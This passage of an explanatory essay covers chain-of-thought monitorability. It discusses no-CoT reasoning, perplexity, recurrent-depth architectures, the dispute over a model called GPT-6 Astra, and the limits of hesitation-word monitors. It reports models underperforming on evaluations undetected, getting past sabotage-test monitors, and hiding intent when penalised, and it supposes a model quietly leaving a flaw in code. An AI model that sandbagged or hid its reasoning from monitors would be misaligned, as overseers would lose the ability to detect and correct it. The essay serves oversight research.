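The limit also applies to each stretch between written results, not to the whole chain. If a model can look up three facts in a row without writing anything, it could write down only the third result, then repeat the process. After ten written results, it would have done 30 lookups, and a reader would have seen the results of only ten.

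OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, examined what raises no-CoT capability. One cause is lower perplexity in the base model, which is the model after pretraining and before any further training. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_t\Big)$$

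Here $p_t$ is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A perplexity of 8 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. The link probably exists because much text gives a result without the working, so a model that can do the working internally predicts such text better.

Some architecture changes also improved reasoning without a CoT. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can raise CoT controllability, a model's ability to shape its own CoT on request. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor through their CoT as they scale.

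Other evidence on perplexity supports this. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) reports a strong correlation between base models' perplexity and the no-CoT abilities of models built from them, and calls on every frontier developer to publish its own figures. OpenAI has released its base models' perplexity. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

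Results from the arithmetic tests by Greenblatt and by Baherwani and colleagues are roughly comparable, since Opus 4.5 scored almost the same on both. Without filler or reasoning, GPT-4 got 10.5% right, GPT-5.2 got 25.0% and GPT-5.5 got 99.8%. The jump after GPT-5.2 fits the perplexity account, but between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 accuracy more than doubled while perplexity stayed about the same, so later stages of training probably contribute too. Mowshowitz notes that a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o may also distort the early perplexity figures.

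### The dispute over Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. It could underperform on an evaluation without detection when testers told it to, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors in sabotage tests. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding that monitorability was lower "across most output token lengths", even for monitors that read everything the model wrote and did, so shorter chains can't be the whole explanation.

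In March 2026, OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought. That ability has since improved sharply. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the success rate for controlling chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens rose from 1.7% with GPT-5.5 Thinking to 16.1% with Sol and 60.9% with Astra.

Capability without a CoT had also risen. UK AISI estimated that Astra could solve, without a CoT, half of the math problems that take a person roughly 30 minutes. This time horizon is far longer than those of earlier GPT models, though AISI warned that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data.

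The public argument was mostly about something else. The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, in which the model runs some of its layers several times before it produces a token. If $F$ is the repeated block of layers, the hidden states go through

$$h^{(k)} = F\big(h^{(k-1)}\big), \qquad k = 1,\dots,r$$

and only $h^{(r)}$ moves on to the remaining layers. OpenAI has not published Astra's design, but DeepSeek V3's 61 layers can illustrate the effect. If that model ran its middle 41 layers three times, each token would pass through 10 + 123 + 10 = 143 layers. In the grid of tokens and layers, dots add columns, which anyone can see in the text. Recurrent depth adds rows, and the text looks the same whether the model ran the block once or fifty times. It also removes the main restriction on filler, which can't lengthen a sequence of dependent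 steps.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied within hours that the depth of computation in the company's current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He agreed that monitorability was getting worse but denied that architecture was the reason. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gives three other causes:

- Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those interactions, which blurs the line around the unsupervised chain.
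- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pretraining has made models much more capable without any written reasoning.

Many critics accepted that Astra's loops might do little harm but objected to the precedent. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts feared other companies would adopt the technique and extend it until models' reasoning became completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Pachocki that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further", others might, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard. Greenblatt, whose filler tests had shown how much models could do without a CoT, wrote that the reported architecture might be the worst single development for AI safety so far. He too worried mainly that developers would next scale up the hidden part of the reasoning.

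Pachocki also co-authored the 2025 paper in which Korbak and colleagues list architectures of this kind as a threat to monitorability and ask developers to publish their monitorability results. Constantin (2026) adds in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the European Union's code of practice has developers report these results to the EU's AI Office.

The evidence so far favours OpenAI on the narrow question. Depth at most doubled, which is a modest change, and base-model perplexity was improving over the same period. But OpenAI's November study lists some architectural changes among those that improve no-CoT reasoning, so the mechanism critics fear is real, even if it contributed little in Astra. Outsiders can't measure its contribution because OpenAI offers no public version of Astra with reasoning switched off.

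The decline also makes Astra's apparent improvement in alignment harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol, which OpenAI presents as a sign of better alignment. If the monitor relied partly on the chain of thought, some of the drop could be due to chains that reveal less.

The trend also appears outside OpenAI's account of one model. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening in its pre-release tests of models. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some are weakening faster than they expected.

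### How much a hesitation word tells a monitor

If chains reveal less in their words, a monitor might turn to the tokens between them. Hesitation words are the easiest to use, because they need no access to the model's internals. An invented example shows how far they go. Suppose that a model gets 10% of its problems wrong, and that hesitation words appear in 60% of its wrong traces and 30% of its right ones. In 1,000 traces, the counts would be:

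| | Wrong | Right | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitation | 60 | 270 | 330 | 18% |
| No hesitation | 40 | 630 | 670 | 6% |
| All traces | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

Hesitation is twice as common in wrong traces, yet 82% of the traces with hesitation are right, because there are so many more right traces to begin with. The same calculation as a formula is

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{hesitation}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.1}{0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.9} \approx 0.18$$

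On OpenAI's measure, this signal would score 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, which is better than a coin toss but far from reliable. It could still help a reviewer decide which traces to check first. Reading only the 330 hesitant traces would uncover 60 of the 100 errors, while reading 330 traces at random would uncover about 33.

Hesitation is a nearly useless signal for rare events. If one trace in 1,000 involved serious misconduct, and hesitation were again twice as common in those traces, only about one hesitant trace in 500 would involve misconduct. We also have no good reason to expect the 60% to carry over from errors to misconduct. Deliberate misconduct need not involve uncertainty, and human liars don't hesitate in any consistent way.

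The invented figures somewhat overstate the difference. In the traces that Hwang and colleagues studied, R1-32B's probability of writing "Wait" at a break was about 1.7 times as high in wrong answers as in right ones, not twice. In models that write "wait" in nearly every trace, the word's presence carries almost no information, so a monitor would have to use its frequency or position.

### Three uses of non-content tokens compared

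Hidden states at non-content tokens and accuracy gains from filler give a monitor two further options.

| | Count hesitation words and breaks | Read hidden states at fillers and markers | Track accuracy gains from filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it catches | traces more likely to contain an error | intermediate results and some upcoming behaviour that the text doesn't show | growth in a model's capacity for unwritten work |
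| What it misses | confident errors and deliberate misconduct | content that the readout can't express, and choices the model makes later | what the model did in any particular trace |
| Access needed | the full chain, not a summary | the model's internals | a way to switch reasoning off and control the prompt |
| How training could spoil it | by removing or copying the words without changing the reasoning | by changing where or how the model stores information | by including test problems, or by teaching the model to underperform |

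Word counts are the easiest signal to collect from a chain of thought, but also the most fragile. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that penalising a model's "bad thoughts" didn't stop most of the misbehaviour and instead led the model to hide its intent. Penalising hesitation words, or just long chains, could similarly remove the warning signs without fixing the errors.

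Such pressure can arise by accident. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that it had unintentionally graded some models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning, but it found no clear reduction in monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

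Lack of access also limits monitoring. OpenAI has hidden the full chain from users since its first reasoning model, o1-preview. Pachocki explains that this was meant to protect chains from pressure to look acceptable, but it also means that only OpenAI can count how often words like "wait" appear in them.

**Reading hidden states** is the only one of the three methods that could show what a model computed at a row of dots in a particular case. The filler decoder can recover numbers and names, but it may not recover an intention to deceive. A readout can also raise false alarms. A rhyme was readable in Qwen3-32B's hidden state at the newline, but the model took the rhyme from elsewhere, so a monitor that treated readable content as a plan would sometimes be wrong about how the model reached its output.

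Because models differ in where they store information, developers would have to validate such a monitor again for each new model. Recurrent depth adds a hidden state for every pass through the recurrent block. These states are still accessible, but researchers would need to check whether existing readouts work on them. Pachocki sees great value in combining CoT monitoring with monitors with direct access to a network's internals.

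**Tracking filler gains.** The accuracy gain from filler is a property of the model as a whole, so a developer can use it as a warning sign before any misconduct happens. But if recurrent depth or better pretraining lets a model solve the test problems immediately, filler helps less and the gain shrinks, even though the model can do more unwritten work than before. GPT-5.5 has already reached that point on arithmetic. A developer should therefore report accuracy both with and without filler, and replace tests that have become too easy.

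Every capability test also relies on the model performing as well as it can. Astra can underperform on request without being detected, which directly threatens this method, because a model that hid its no-CoT ability would appear easier to monitor than it is.

Training might also repair a chain. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a training stage that rewards chains for being informative about the model's own output. The measure is mutual information, which for a question $x$, a chain $c$ and an output $y$ can be written as

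$$I(c;y \mid x) = H(y \mid x) - H(y \mid x, c)$$

where $H$ is uncertainty. The reward is high when reading the chain makes the output much easier to predict. It needs no labels and no monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy a particular monitor. The method improved monitorability in three models whose chains earlier training had made less informative. In models without such damage, it made both CoT monitors and probes better at predicting unsafe replies.

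A fixed row of dots would score zero under this reward because it is the same whatever the output. But a chain that only stated the answer in advance could score well without giving any reasons for it. The reward therefore discourages empty chains more clearly than incomplete ones.

### Harmful tasks that need long reasoning

Defenders of CoT monitoring reply that the worst things a model could do, such as copying itself to another computer unnoticed, probably require long planning. They argue that a long sequence of dependent steps has to pass through the text, even if the model can do a little arithmetic without writing it down.

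Layer counts support the reply. A 61-layer model can do at most 61 layers' worth of dependent steps between written tokens, but about 61,000 over a chain of 1,000 tokens. Doubling the depth raises the limit between tokens to only 122. Running every layer a hundred times would raise it to 6,100, as much as a written chain of 100 tokens allows, so the critics' concern about where recurrent depth could lead is also justified.

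More directly, OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning in ordinary, unrelated text, and suggests that evasion may be a risk mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. When Astra had to solve extra math problems while working on something else, a monitor looking for unrelated math always detected them. However, that monitor had a specific target, which a monitor for unknown misconduct would lack.

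The number of layers is a poor measure of how much a model can do without writing. If AISI's estimate is roughly right, Astra can do math that takes a person half an hour, with at most about twice GPT-4's depth. So this ability can grow a lot while the architecture barely changes. Korbak and colleagues had already warned that fewer tasks will require written reasoning as models become able to reason more internally. They also acknowledge that some dangerous actions need little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes work.

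The necessity argument implies that a long task leaves some of its reasoning in the text, but not that the incriminating part will be there. A model that spends hours on a legitimate programming job has to write out much of the programming. But deciding to leave a known flaw in the code might take only one short step, which the model could compute between two written tokens. The argument is therefore stronger for harmful projects that are difficult throughout than for a small harmful choice within a long, otherwise honest task.
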